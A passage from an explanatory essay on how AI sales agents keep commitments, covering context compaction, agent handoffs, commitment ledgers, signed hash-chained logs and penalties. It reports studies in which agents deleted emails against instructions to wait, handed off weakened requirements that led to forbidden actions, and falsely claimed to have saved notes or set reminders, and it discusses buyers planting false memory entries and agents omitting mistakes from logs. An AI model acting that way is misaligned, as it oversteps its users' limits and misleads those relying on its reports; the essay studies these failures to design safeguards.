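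Finally, a newer instruction can override the promise even when the promise is still in the agent's context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it never deleted anything. After compaction, when the user sent a short message such as "continue", the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary omitted the instruction to wait. But when the user repeated the instruction to wait after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. On Friday, a new price list could have the same effect as "continue" if it doesn't mention existing holds.

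Both compaction studies concern instructions that a user gave to an agent. Neither tested promises that an agent made to an outsider, which summaries might preserve better or worse than user instructions.

### When the model or the agent changes

Replacing the model should do less damage than one might expect, because the old model never stored Monday's promise. In *LEDGER*, Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) built a memory system for coding agents and switched the model that runs it halfway through a simulated history, keeping the stored facts. In the second half, the system answered 95.4% of questions correctly, compared with 95.7% when the replacement model had run it from the start. This shows that the facts survive a change of model, but the new model may still treat a promise differently, since models differ widely in how often they drop one.

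Handing the work to another agent is riskier, since the second agent usually gets a note instead of the whole history. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent correctly found that a document could not be sent because it lacked a security approval. The handoff note described the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document. After several simulated rounds of compression, 97.2% of such notes no longer presented the requirement as binding. A price hold could weaken in the same way, from "we must sell to A at this price until 2 December" to "A expects a low price".

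Sun and colleagues repaired a set of damaged notes by adding four items: a label telling the agent to stop, the missing requirement, the person who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The rate was 7.0% when they left out only the stop label, and stayed at zero when they left out any one of the other items. The stop label therefore seems to matter most, though the tasks were synthetic and the second agent could not see the original policy.

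But a fixed set of fields can't capture everything. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that most information loss across a chain of agents comes from writing each note from the previous one. It also suggests that a writer leaves out observations it does not yet know are important. On Monday, A might mention that it is using the quote in its own bid. The agent might treat this as small talk, but A's use of the quote may determine whether it can enforce the hold under promissory estoppel. The supplier should therefore keep the full transcript, and anyone who summarises the deal should work from it.

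The old agent may also keep running after the handover, leaving two agents able to change the same promise. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a protocol for stored agent data that takes away the old agent's right to make changes before giving it to the new one. Copying the records to a second agent does not by itself give that agent authority over them.

### Promises that nothing could carry out

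Better memory doesn't help with a promise that the agent could never have kept. In October 2026 Tang and colleagues measured how often models make such promises. Their test of feasibility depends only on the agent's setup. A promise is feasible if the agent's tools and runtime offer at least one way to perform the promised action when its condition arises and within the time allowed. Besides the tools, they check whether the agent can act after its reply ends, schedule later actions, remember across sessions, and pass work to other people.

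They distinguish three types of failure:

- **Capability.** No tool performs the action. An agent without email promises to send a summary.
- **Temporal.** The action falls at a time when the agent will not be running, and it has no scheduler. It promises a reminder for tomorrow.
- **Agentive.** Somebody else would have to act, and the agent has no way to ask them. It promises that a colleague will call back.

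A price hold that the agent cannot carry out looks like a capability failure, similar to "I'll remember that next time".

The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, such as a request for a reminder to pay the rent. They tested each model on these requests in five set-ups: one with no tools, one with basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and three that added a scheduler, a memory store or a ticket system to the basic tools. With no tools and no information about their runtime, four small open models failed in 45.9% of replies. Most of these failures were empty promises, but in 8.7% of replies the model claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4% of replies, because it usually admitted that it could not do what the user wanted.

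A scheduler cut the small models' failure rate to 14.8%, while a memory store cut it only to 28.8%. In about one reply in ten, a small model with a memory store said it had saved something when it had not called the save tool. So when an agent tells a supplier it has made a note, the supplier can't assume the note exists.

The 45.9% figure is probably too high. The automatic checker sometimes misclassified honest answers as empty promises, and after correcting for this, Tang and colleagues put the rate at 31.5% or more. Just over half the requests came from templates the researchers wrote, and models failed less often on requests from real voice assistants and customer support. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the replies, including its own.

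Tang and colleagues tried three fixes. The first gives the model a description, in plain sentences, of what its runtime can and cannot do. The second, a "capability card", adds an instruction to use the right tool or decline. The third runs the checker on each reply and has the model rewrite any reply that fails. The table gives the change for the small models in percentage points. Over-refusal means declining a request that the agent could have served, so it cannot occur in the set-up with no tools, where the agent could not serve any request.

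| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Over-refusal, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting looks best, although it raised over-refusal by 5.0 points in the set-up with a memory store. However, it only removes the false promise from the reply and does not make the missing tool call, so A would get an honest answer but no price hold. If the supplier wants its agent to offer holds, its software should block any message that offers one until the hold is recorded.

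### What a commitment ledger records

A commitment ledger keeps each open promise as a separate entry with fixed fields. Suppose Monday was 2 November, the price was $80 a bracket, and the hold covered 500 brackets.

| Field | Entry for the price hold | What the field prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | The supplier | A new agent treating the promise as its predecessor's |
| Creditor | Buyer A, through the manager who asked for the quote | Taking a cancellation from the wrong person |
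| Condition | A orders up to 500 brackets | Making parts before anyone has ordered them |
| Action | Sell at $80 each | Remembering that there was a deal but not its terms |
| Deadline | End of 2 December | Dropping the hold early or honouring it forever |
| Status | Open | Acting on a promise that A has cancelled |

Each entry should also link to the message that contained the promise, so that anyone can check the wording. The status needs more values than "open" and "closed". The agents in the experiment by Wei and colleagues could mark a promise as "open", "released", "done" or "on hold", and record who caused the change. A supplier would probably add "expired" and "broken", since a hold that A let lapse differs from one the supplier refused to honour. The ledger also needs a rule on who may cancel a promise. Without one, the agents in the experiment recorded cancellations from people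 who had no authority to make them.

On Monday the agent writes the entry before it sends the quote. If the write fails, it gives A an ordinary quote with no hold. The same step should put the $80 price into the supplier's order system. Otherwise the agent could remember the hold on Friday but be unable to sell at that price.

**Recall.** When A writes on Friday, the software looks up A in the ledger and gives the model every open entry along with A's message. The model shouldn't have to decide to search, because a session that starts blank contains no sign of earlier promises. Wang and colleagues' results support keeping the entries separate from the summary. Ordinary compaction preserved 17% of the instructions they planted in long conversations, while a separate program that extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary preserved over 90%.

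Software should also track the deadline, because keeping a to-do list does not make an agent check the time. In Liu and Gabriel's simulated week, agents that kept a list acted wrongly less often than those in the other competitive set-ups, but they still scored only 62.8% overall.

**Amendment.** On 12 November the supplier offers A delivery in January instead of March if A will pay $84, and A's manager accepts. The agent keeps the $80 version of the entry, gives it an end date, and opens a new version that links to the manager's acceptance. The supplier can then look up what A was entitled to on 9 November if the two sides later disagree about it. If A had ignored the offer, the price would still be $80.

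Another of the supplier's forty sessions might try to change the same entry at that moment, working from the old version. In He and Yu's protocol, each change has to name the version it replaces, and the store rejects the change if that version is no longer current. They checked a model of the protocol across 2.8 million possible states and found no violation. The check tested the bookkeeping and did not involve a language model.

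**Discharge.** On 30 November, after weeks of silence, A orders 500 brackets. This meets the promise's condition, but the status changes to "done" only when the order system shows a confirmed sale at $84, not when the agent says it has placed the order. The January delivery then gets its own entry. If A had never ordered, ordinary software could have marked the hold as expired on 3 December.

### What researchers have tested so far

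*GENEGO* is a negotiating agent with a record of every offer it has made or agreed to, because agents that run on a single prompt tend to forget past offers and contradict themselves. It also estimates what the other side wants and has a rule that stops it from accepting a bad deal. It averaged 22.0 points per negotiation, against 19.1 for an agent that had only a strong prompt. The comparison tests these features together, so it doesn't show how much the record contributed. The scores measure how well the agent bargained, not whether it honoured the deal afterwards.

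The LEDGER system stores facts rather than promises. A language model proposes facts from each session, and fixed rules determine which are current. If a user says that a service runs on version 14 of a database and an old document lists version 12, the system keeps 14 and marks 12 as disputed. If a log later shows an upgrade to version 16, the system makes 16 the current value and gives 14 an end date. On simulated coding histories that the developers had not used for tuning, a version of LEDGER that also searches old conversations answered 91.1% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for a model that received the entire history every time.

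The end dates suit a price hold that is later amended. But LEDGER never lets the assistant's own messages set a value, because it treats them as guesses. On a standard set of questions about past chats, the fact store alone answered only 3% of those about what the assistant had said. Ignoring the agent's messages makes sense for databases, where they are poor evidence, but an agent also makes its promises in those messages. A supplier that installed LEDGER unchanged would keep good records of other facts, but not of its own commitments. Islam and colleagues also point out that they tested only recall, and that no agent used the memory to carry out a task.

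In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and test what agents do with their records. They borrow the idea of a transaction from databases. An agent first stores new information as a draft. The system then checks the evidence, the dates, any conflict with existing records, and whether the sources are still valid. It blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while drafts are pending. If a record later proves wrong, the system also withdraws or flags whatever agents derived from it.

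Across 90 test cases, MemTX had the highest success rate with four of the five models. With GPT-5.5, a rival method scored slightly higher, 78% against 76%. But in a quarter of 24 separate refund episodes, the rival took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, which MemTX never did with any model. These tests check whether an agent holds back when a record is bad and still completes some legitimate tasks. They do not test whether it keeps a promise to an outsider weeks later, when doing so has become expensive.

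*GenCoord* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its agents share a simulated world and divide up work such as supplying oak planks or building a roof. The paper records separately whether they form a commitment, complete the handoff, fulfil the commitment and finish the task. A supplier could test its own agent the same way by counting how many holds it offers, records, recalls and honours. A single success rate would not show at which of these steps promises fail.

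### Can an agent owe what it does not remember?

One might object that an agent cannot be bound by a promise it does not remember. Friday's session did not make the promise and may have had no way to learn of it, so it seems odd to say that the session ought to have kept it.

This is largely right about blame, and nobody gains by scolding Friday's session. But the supplier is the one bound by the promise, and it could have known about it, since the promise was made in its name through its own software. Firms also lose track of promises when staff leave, and they still have to honour them or pay.

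Forgetting doesn't release people from their promises either. If you agree to drive a friend to the airport and forget, the friend may forgive you sooner than if you had stayed in bed on purpose, but you should still offer to pay for the taxi.

This rule also makes practical sense because A cannot inspect or improve the supplier's memory, whereas the supplier can install a ledger or stop its agent from making long-term promises. If forgetting cancelled the obligation, the supplier would save money by keeping worse records.

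The objection is stronger when a promise has no principal behind it, as with the Hangzhou chatbot's offer of compensation. But even if the chatbot had remembered that promise perfectly, it would not have been binding.

So the agent's forgetfulness mainly affects what the supplier should let it say. An agent with a working ledger can offer a 30-day hold. If the ledger is down, the agent should make only offers that expire when the conversation ends.

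### Entries that are out of date or false

An agent that trusts its ledger can also keep promises it shouldn't. Suppose A's manager phones a human salesperson to give up the January delivery slot, and nobody updates the ledger. The agent sees an open promise, holds the slot for A and turns buyer B away.

A false entry is harder to spot. A buyer might falsely write, "As we agreed last week, you're holding $60 until June." If the agent summarises this as a fact, the entry will look like any other in the next session. *Always-On Agents* describes the general problem, in which someone plants false information during an ordinary exchange and it takes effect long after they have gone.

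The memory systems above could make this worse, because they treat what the user says as reliable. LEDGER gives user messages its highest trust level, and MemTX exempts user input from its test of how confident the writer is. That is reasonable when the user is a programmer describing their own project, but in a sales conversation the user is the buyer, who wants a lower price and so has a reason to misstate what the agent promised.

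Promises need a different rule, under which an entry changes only on the basis of a message from the party that the change disadvantages. Only the supplier's own outgoing messages can create a promise to A, so A's claims about what the supplier said are not enough. Only A's messages can release the supplier from that promise. An amendment that disadvantages both sides needs a message from each. This rule would stop the $60 entry, because the agent would find no such offer among the supplier's sent messages.

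Software has to enforce the rule on every attempt, because agents try again after a refusal. In some of Li and colleagues' harder cases, MemTX correctly refused an outdated entry, but the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction and the system no longer detected that it was late. In other cases, agents copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source, and none of the nine methods detected this with any model.

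A false entry in the ledger does not create an obligation. The ledger is evidence of what the supplier promised, and if the supplier never offered $60, A has no claim to that price. He and Yu say of their own protocol that accepting a record does not make it true. The agent might, however, read the entry and write back, "Yes, we're holding $60 for you until June." A buyer who invented the hold could hardly claim to have relied on that message in good faith. But a buyer who had honestly confused two suppliers' quotes might well rely on it, and the supplier could then have to honor a price it never meant to offer. The agent should therefore open the original message before confirming an old promise.

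## Records of an agent's statements that both sides can check

Suppose A orders 500 brackets at $80, and the supplier replies that its ledger shows no price hold. A's transcript contains the promise, but the supplier's log doesn't. Each firm stores its own record and could have edited it, so an arbitrator would have to guess which one to believe.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) criticizes the usual way of monitoring agents, in which the software that runs an agent also writes the log of its actions. A faulty agent can leave out its mistakes, and the firm operating it can rewrite the log before anyone else sees it. A log that accepts only additions is harder to falsify, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the log is stored on the operator's systems. For example, a supplier whose agent agreed to hold a price could keep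 two logs and give an arbitrator the one that omits the agreement.

### Signatures and receipts

A digital signature would settle much of this dispute. The supplier keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes a signature from the secret key and the exact text of a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text. If someone changes $80 to $60, the check fails. So once A holds a signed copy of Monday's quote, the supplier can't plausibly deny sending it, and A can't pass off a better quote as the supplier's. The digital signature might also meet the signature requirement in the US rule on merchants' price holds, since a supplier that uses its key to sign every quote would struggle to argue that it didn't mean to sign.

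The supplier might say that someone stole its key on Tuesday and forged a quote dated Monday. Figuera proposes ignoring the date in the message and using the time an independent log received it, which a thief can't backdate. A quote logged on Monday therefore still counts as the supplier's, even if the key was stolen on Tuesday.

A signed quote doesn't show what happened afterwards, though. If A agrees on 12 November to pay $84 for delivery in January, A could later produce only the older quote for $80. The supplier can show that the price changed only if it holds A's signed acceptance. Each firm therefore needs the other's signature on every message that matters, and signed receipts for its own messages. A recipient might refuse to sign for bad news, such as the withdrawal of an offer, so the firms should agree in advance on what else counts as delivery.

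Figuera's own protocol, Sello, produces receipts when an agent uses an online service. The service signs a record of the request it received, encrypts the record so only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. The agent never holds the service's key, so it can't forge the record. If A's ordering system issued receipts like these, the supplier could check what its agent had told A even if the agent had kept no notes. But A could sign a receipt for a quote it never received, so an arbitrator should give more weight to the supplier's signature on the quote.

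A Sello receipt takes up 467 bytes and about half a millisecond of computing time, so issuing one adds little overhead. But Figuera admits that services have no reason yet to issue receipts, and that none were issuing them in 2026.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Two firms that exchange a handful of signed messages can keep them all. A supplier with a million messages needs a way to show that it hasn't removed or rewritten any, and hash functions make this possible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256, a common choice. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

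In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If $m_i$ is the $i$-th message and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(m_i)),$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. Each hash thus depends on every earlier message. If A writes down Friday's hash, the supplier can't afterwards alter, delete or insert anything before Friday without producing a different one. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

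But checking a chain is slow. To confirm that Monday's quote is in a chain that has since grown by a million messages, A has to recompute a million steps, which takes about 32 megabytes of other messages' hashes.

A Merkle tree shortens the work by combining the hashes in pairs. Suppose the log has eight messages and the price hold is message 3. The supplier's software hashes each message, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single one, called the root. The supplier signs the root and gives it to A. To prove that the price hold is in the log, the supplier sends A an inclusion proof, which consists of three more hashes: that of message 4, the joint hash of messages 1 and 2, and the joint hash of messages 5 to 8. A hashes its own copy of message 3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If A arrives at the signed root, the price hold is in the log.

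Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log with $n$ entries needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million entries, $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$, so the proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A also wants to know that the supplier hasn't rewritten the log since A last looked. Suppose A saved the root when there were four messages, and there are now eight. The supplier sends a consistency proof, which in this case is the joint hash of messages 5 to 8. A combines it with the saved root, and if the result is the new root, the first four messages are unchanged. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives the proof's maximum length for a log of $n$ entries as $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, which is 21 hashes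 or 672 bytes for a million entries.

The proofs contain only hashes, but someone can still work out a short message from its hash. If customer B received message 4, its proof includes the hash of message 3. If B also knows how the supplier words its quotes, it could try every price from $60 to $100 until one produced the same hash. To prevent this, the supplier can add a long random number to each message before hashing it and give that number only to the customer who receives that message.

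None of this mathematics shows that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that combines hash chains with Merkle trees, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. A search can also return incomplete results. Figuera points out that if a log holds twenty matching receipts and its operator returns only ten, all ten will pass every check. A can tolerate this because it keeps its own signed copies, but an outside auditor needs to download the whole log or compare several logs run by different operators.

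### How Certificate Transparency deals with split views

Inclusion and consistency proofs check a log only against the roots that one person has already seen. The supplier could therefore keep two versions of the log, showing A one that contains the price hold and showing an auditor one that omits it. Both readers' checks would succeed as long as the supplier only added entries to each version and never changed or removed any. This is called a split view, and engineers who secure websites have worked on the problem for years.

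When a browser connects to a bank, it has to know that the public key it receives belongs to the bank. A company called a certificate authority vouches for this in a signed certificate. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities, so one careless or dishonest authority could give an impostor a certificate in the bank's name. Certificate Transparency has authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs. Anyone can run a monitor that scans the logs and alerts the bank to a certificate it never requested.

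*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) describes how Certificate Transparency works. A certificate authority submits a certificate to a log, whose operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add the certificate to the log's Merkle tree within a set time, typically up to 24 hours. The major browsers require timestamps from two or more logs before they accept a certificate. This system helped expose rogue certificates issued by Symantec, then a large authority.

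A dishonest log operator could still help an impostor. In an example from *Gyokuro* (2026), the operator shows browsers a version of the log that includes the fraudulent certificate and shows monitors a version without it. The browsers accept the certificate as open to public scrutiny, but nobody who would object to it can see it.

The two groups can catch the operator by comparing the roots they hold. Every root carries the operator's signature and the number of entries it covers. If a browser and a monitor hold different roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures prove the operator's misconduct. If the numbers differ, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, and the operator won't be able to produce one. Laurie and colleagues mention this comparison, which engineers call gossip, but don't define a method for it. They say that until one is in place, users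 have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Using software that searches for attacks automatically, Treitz and Künnemann found that basic Certificate Transparency identifies the guilty party only if the log is honest. Google's Chrome browser collects a random sample of timestamps from users who have agreed to share them, and Google checks that the logs contain the matching certificates. This removes the need to assume an honest log. A proposal for gossip still needed that assumption, probably in part because an operator can leave a certificate out of the log. Everyone then sees the same root, and only someone who holds the timestamp can tell that the certificate is missing. So A should not only compare roots with others but also keep its signed quote and check that the quote appears in the supplier's log.

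Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent computer that signs a log's root only after checking that it is consistent with the roots it signed before. Suppose A accepts a root only if at least 11 of 15 witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need 22 signatures, so at least seven witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 such devices, though one team is behind them all, so they are less independent. Witnesses receive only hashes, so the supplier could use them without revealing any customer's prices.

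Without witnesses, participants may be slow to detect a split view. According to *Fortress* (2026), transparency systems generally guarantee only that honest participants will discover one eventually. *Fortress* proposes letting participants compare records through existing contacts, such as the people in a messaging app's address book. This method suits friends better than buyers competing for the same factory.

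### When the log is honest and the agent is not

Suppose the supplier keeps one log, with witnesses, and shows everyone the same root. On Monday its agent tells A that capacity is full until March, and on Tuesday it tells B that January is available. The log records both statements accurately. A and B will find nothing wrong when they compare roots, because neither can read the other's entry. Only someone who can read both conversations can catch the contradiction.

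Certificate Transparency avoids this difficulty because certificates are public and anyone may read the whole log. Laurie and colleagues warn that even these logs can reveal the names of websites that their owners had not advertised. A supplier's conversations contain its customers' prices, order sizes and launch dates. Publishing them would harm the customers the log was supposed to protect, and might help competing firms coordinate their prices.

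An auditor could read a sample of the conversations in confidence and report only the contradictions. A marketplace operator could appoint one for every supplier that trades there, which would be better than letting each supplier hire its own. But the auditor would learn more than the customers had chosen to tell it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests this risk with sets of sessions in which no single session connects a person to a particular service. The researchers kept a set only if at least two of three AI models could infer the connection from the sessions combined. An auditor could combine a rush order in one conversation with a delivery address in another and learn what A is about to launch.

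A tribunal that can order disclosure would intrude on fewer people, because it reads the conversations only after a dispute has begun. It can also limit who sees them, for example by letting A's lawyers, but not its managers, read B's conversation. The log makes such an order harder to evade. If the tribunal asks for all of Tuesday's entries and the supplier leaves out its conversation with B, the remaining entries will not produce the root the supplier signed. The main drawback is that A will start a case only if it suspects something, and the supplier's answer to B gives A no reason for suspicion.

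A shared registry could hold the facts that customers plan around and leave the conversations private. Suppose the supplier builds a Merkle tree from its production calendar each morning, with one entry per month, and publishes the signed root. When its agent tells A that January is full, it attaches the January entry and a proof, which reveal nothing about the other months. B gets the same entry and root that day, so the agent can't support two different answers unless the supplier publishes two roots (a split view), which comparing roots would catch. However, the supplier can still mislead everyone equally by putting a false entry in the calendar, and the method works only for facts listed in advance.

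The most private option is a query that reveals only whether a conflict exists. *Gyokuro* concerns a simpler tool, private membership testing, which lets someone check whether an item is in a database without revealing which item. The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the computer's owner cannot look into. A similar system could hold everything the supplier's agents have said and tell A only whether the supplier has told anyone since Monday that January is free.

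Even a yes-or-no answer leaks information, because a yes tells A that another firm is looking for capacity in January. If A can ask any question, it can learn much more. Suppose A knows that B's price falls within a $64 range. A could ask whether the supplier has quoted anyone less than the midpoint, halve the range with each answer, and find the price to the dollar in six questions. The system should therefore check only statements the supplier has made to A, limit how often A can ask, and perhaps send a yes to an auditor instead of A.

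For facts like capacity and delivery dates, the published calendar seems the best of these options, because nobody has to read anyone's conversation. Other contradictions still require a person to read the conversations, and a tribunal is the least intrusive reader once somebody has grounds for complaint.

### What exists in 2026

Companies have built several kinds of record for AI agents that buy and sell. Most cover the payment or the contract rather than the conversation that led to it.

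| Question in a dispute | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How much did A pay? | The payment system's record |
| Did A allow its agent to spend that much? | A signed payment mandate |
| Which terms governed the sale? | A copy of the terms, with their hash attached to the payment |
| Which firm answers for the supplier's agent? | A register of agents, if one existed |
| What did the agent tell A about January? | Only a record of the conversation |

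A payment mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as first published in September 2025, lets a shopper sign a mandate in advance with limits on the purchase, or approve a specific basket whose contents and price the seller has already signed. If A's agent paid for 500 brackets this way, the supplier could not later claim that the basket listed $84. But the protection starts at checkout, so it would not cover the price the supplier quoted weeks before A was ready to buy. Four Pillars, a research firm, lists other payment and identity protocols backed by companies such as Stripe, Coinbase, OpenAI and Visa, all launched within about a year.

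The Legal Context Protocol adds the terms of the deal. Integra Ledger, a technology company, and the American Arbitration Association, which runs a large share of private arbitration in the United States, released it on 24 June 2026. Google and IBM are among its founding contributors. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how the buyer's agent fetches the terms before it commits and checks them against a hash the seller quoted. The payment then carries the hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they disagree later, either side can hash its copy and compare the result with the hash in the payment. The association says the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable", only provable.

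How much the Legal Context Protocol proves depends on how much of it a firm adopts. A draft of its specification, *The Standard*, requires only a small file on the firm's website with a link to the firm's terms. A hash of the terms and a signed acceptance are both optional. A supplier that published only the link could replace the linked document the next day.

Because the hash is sent with a payment, the protocol would not normally record Monday's price hold, for which A paid nothing. But the terms can be specific to a single deal. If A paid a dollar for the hold, and the hashed document set out the hold's terms, A would have an option contract and proof of its terms.

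These records all depend on knowing whose key made a signature. Creating a key costs nothing, so a supplier could use a new one for every agent and abandon it after a dispute. *The Standard* relies on the certificate of the firm's website, which ties the terms to a web address. But a web address costs only a few dollars and may reveal little about its owner.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent register that ties each agent to one or more identified people or companies, and argue that organisations should deal only with registered agents. The proposal has not been tested empirically, and a register would not stop a supplier from registering its agent to a subsidiary with no money. Without waiting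 for a register, A can ask the supplier to sign the agent's key with the company's long-term key. The signature chain then leads to a firm that A can sue, even if the supplier later replaces the agent.

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty to keep logs. According to Figuera, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisations using them to keep the logs for six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

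These duties will do little for A. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and an agent that sells brackets almost certainly falls outside it. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require signatures or a copy for the other party. Six months is long enough for a 30-day price hold, but a buyer of goods in the United States generally has four years to sue. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well as for the agent's owner, so the regulator could read it in an investigation without the owner's cooperation. Nobody had built this when Figuera proposed it.

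### What a good record leaves open

An agent or a salesperson can always leave the recorded channel. If someone at the supplier phones A's manager and says that January is full after all, the call leaves no signed record. Figuera describes the same gap in Sello, where an agent that contacts no participating service produces no receipts, so its owner can't tell whether it was idle or active elsewhere. The two firms could agree that only signed messages count as promises. A would then know to ask for a signed version of anything important before acting on it. Such a clause shouldn't protect a supplier that deliberately lied on the phone.

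A permanent log can also conflict with the law on personal data. A quote usually names a manager, and people in the EU can in some circumstances require a firm to erase data about them. If the supplier removed an entry from a Merkle tree, every later root would stop matching. The supplier can avoid this by putting only hashes in the log and storing the messages elsewhere, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends for sensitive records. To erase a message, the supplier deletes the text and the random number that was hashed with it, which leaves a hash that nobody can realistically trace back to the text. The supplier can then no longer prove what it said. EU law lets a firm keep data that it needs for legal claims, so the supplier should usually keep the text at least until the promise has ended and the deadline for suing over it has passed.

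Even with a perfect log, the two sides may disagree about whether the agent contradicted itself. The agent could truthfully tell A "full until March" and B "available in January" if A asked about 5,000 units and B about 50, or if the supplier has a second production line that can't make A's part. Software is not yet reliable at spotting such conflicts, even within one document. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) looked for contradictions in ten companies' privacy policies, such as a promise to collect no personal information followed by a statement that the company collects email addresses. Two older tools found no true contradictions. Language models found some, but no single combination of model and prompt found them all, and the researchers had no agreed list of correct answers to measure against.

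The supplier can make the comparison easier by having its agent record the product, quantity, and month alongside the sentence, and the time as of which it was true. If the agent records on Monday that there is no January capacity for 500 brackets, and on Tuesday that it has offered B 500 of the same brackets for January, the only thing left to check is whether something changed overnight. A logged production calendar would show whether another customer had cancelled on Monday evening.

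## Penalties, deposits and reputation as reasons to keep a promise

A signed quote lets buyer A prove that the supplier broke its word, but the supplier loses nothing unless that proof leads to a penalty, such as a fine, a forfeited deposit or lost business. A commitment device is an arrangement that attaches a penalty to breaking one's word or makes breaking it impossible, and a supplier can have good reason to want one.

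### Why a supplier would want to be bound

Suppose A is choosing between the supplier and a rival. The supplier offers to hold its price at $80 per bracket for an order of 500. At that price A saves $300 compared with the rival, and the supplier earns $1,000. But once A has turned the rival away, the supplier could add 80 cents to each bracket and collect another $400. A would have to pay, and would end up $100 worse off than if it had chosen the rival.

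| | Supplier keeps its price | Supplier raises its price |
|---|---|---|
| A relies on the hold | A gains $300, supplier gains $1,000 | A loses $100, supplier gains $1,400 |
| A buys from the rival | Neither gains anything | Neither gains anything |

If the supplier is free to raise the price, A can predict that it will, since $1,400 is more than $1,000. So A buys from the rival and the supplier earns nothing. Now suppose the supplier owes a $500 penalty if it raises the price. Raising it would bring in only $900, so the supplier keeps its promise and A relies on it. The supplier never pays the penalty, and it earns $1,000 instead of nothing because it gave up an option.

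Schelling (1956) explains in *An Essay on Bargaining* why corporations benefit from the "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. Since an AI agent owns nothing, any penalty falls on its principal. Researchers have to measure whether the model itself responds to a penalty.

### What words alone can convey

Without a penalty, the agent's promise is cheap talk, a non-binding statement that the speaker loses nothing by making. A supplier that plans to raise its price gains from promising not to, so A learns very little from the promise.

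Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that an informed speaker will in effect reveal only a range that contains the truth. Suppose A asks the agent how many spare brackets to stock. The agent knows the right number, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, but it wants A to buy 100 more than that. If A believed exact figures, the agent would inflate them.

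The agent can credibly say "below 300" or "above 300", though. A then orders the middle of the range, which is 150 or 650. If the right number is 300, the agent would like A to buy 400, and 150 and 650 are equally far from 400. The agent therefore prefers the smaller order when the right number is below 300 and the larger one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If the agent wanted to oversell by 250 brackets or more, nothing it said would be credible.

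### How large a penalty has to be

Let $g$ be what the supplier gains by breaking its word, $p$ the chance that someone detects and proves it, and $L$ what the supplier then loses. Breaking its word earns the supplier $g - pL$ on average, so the penalty deters when

$$pL \ge g, \quad\text{or}\quad L \ge \frac{g}{p}.$$

A will certainly notice if its own price goes up, so a penalty a little over $400 protects the price hold. Contradictory statements to different buyers are harder to catch. Suppose January is free, but the agent tells A that capacity is full until March so that A will pay $400 for a place in the queue. If A has a 25% chance of finding out, the deposit has to be at least $400 / 0.25 = $1,600. With a deposit of only $1,000, the supplier would still gain $150 on average by lying. If the supplier must also refund the $400 when caught, the refund counts towards the total and a deposit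 of $1,200 is enough.

Better detection makes smaller deposits possible, which is one reason to keep records that both sides can check. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, sets each agent's minimum deposit with an inequality of this kind. For one type of cheating, manipulating the timing of work, it lists detection chances of about 0, 0.67 and at least 0.90 under different levels of checking. If the gain from cheating were $400, the required deposit would be about $600 at the middle level and under $450 at the highest, while no deposit would be large enough at the lowest.

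The deposit also has to cover what the supplier could gain from all its sessions at once. If its agent tells the same lie in forty sessions, the supplier gains $16,000, so a single $1,600 deposit will not deter it even if it is certain to be caught.

### When future business is enough

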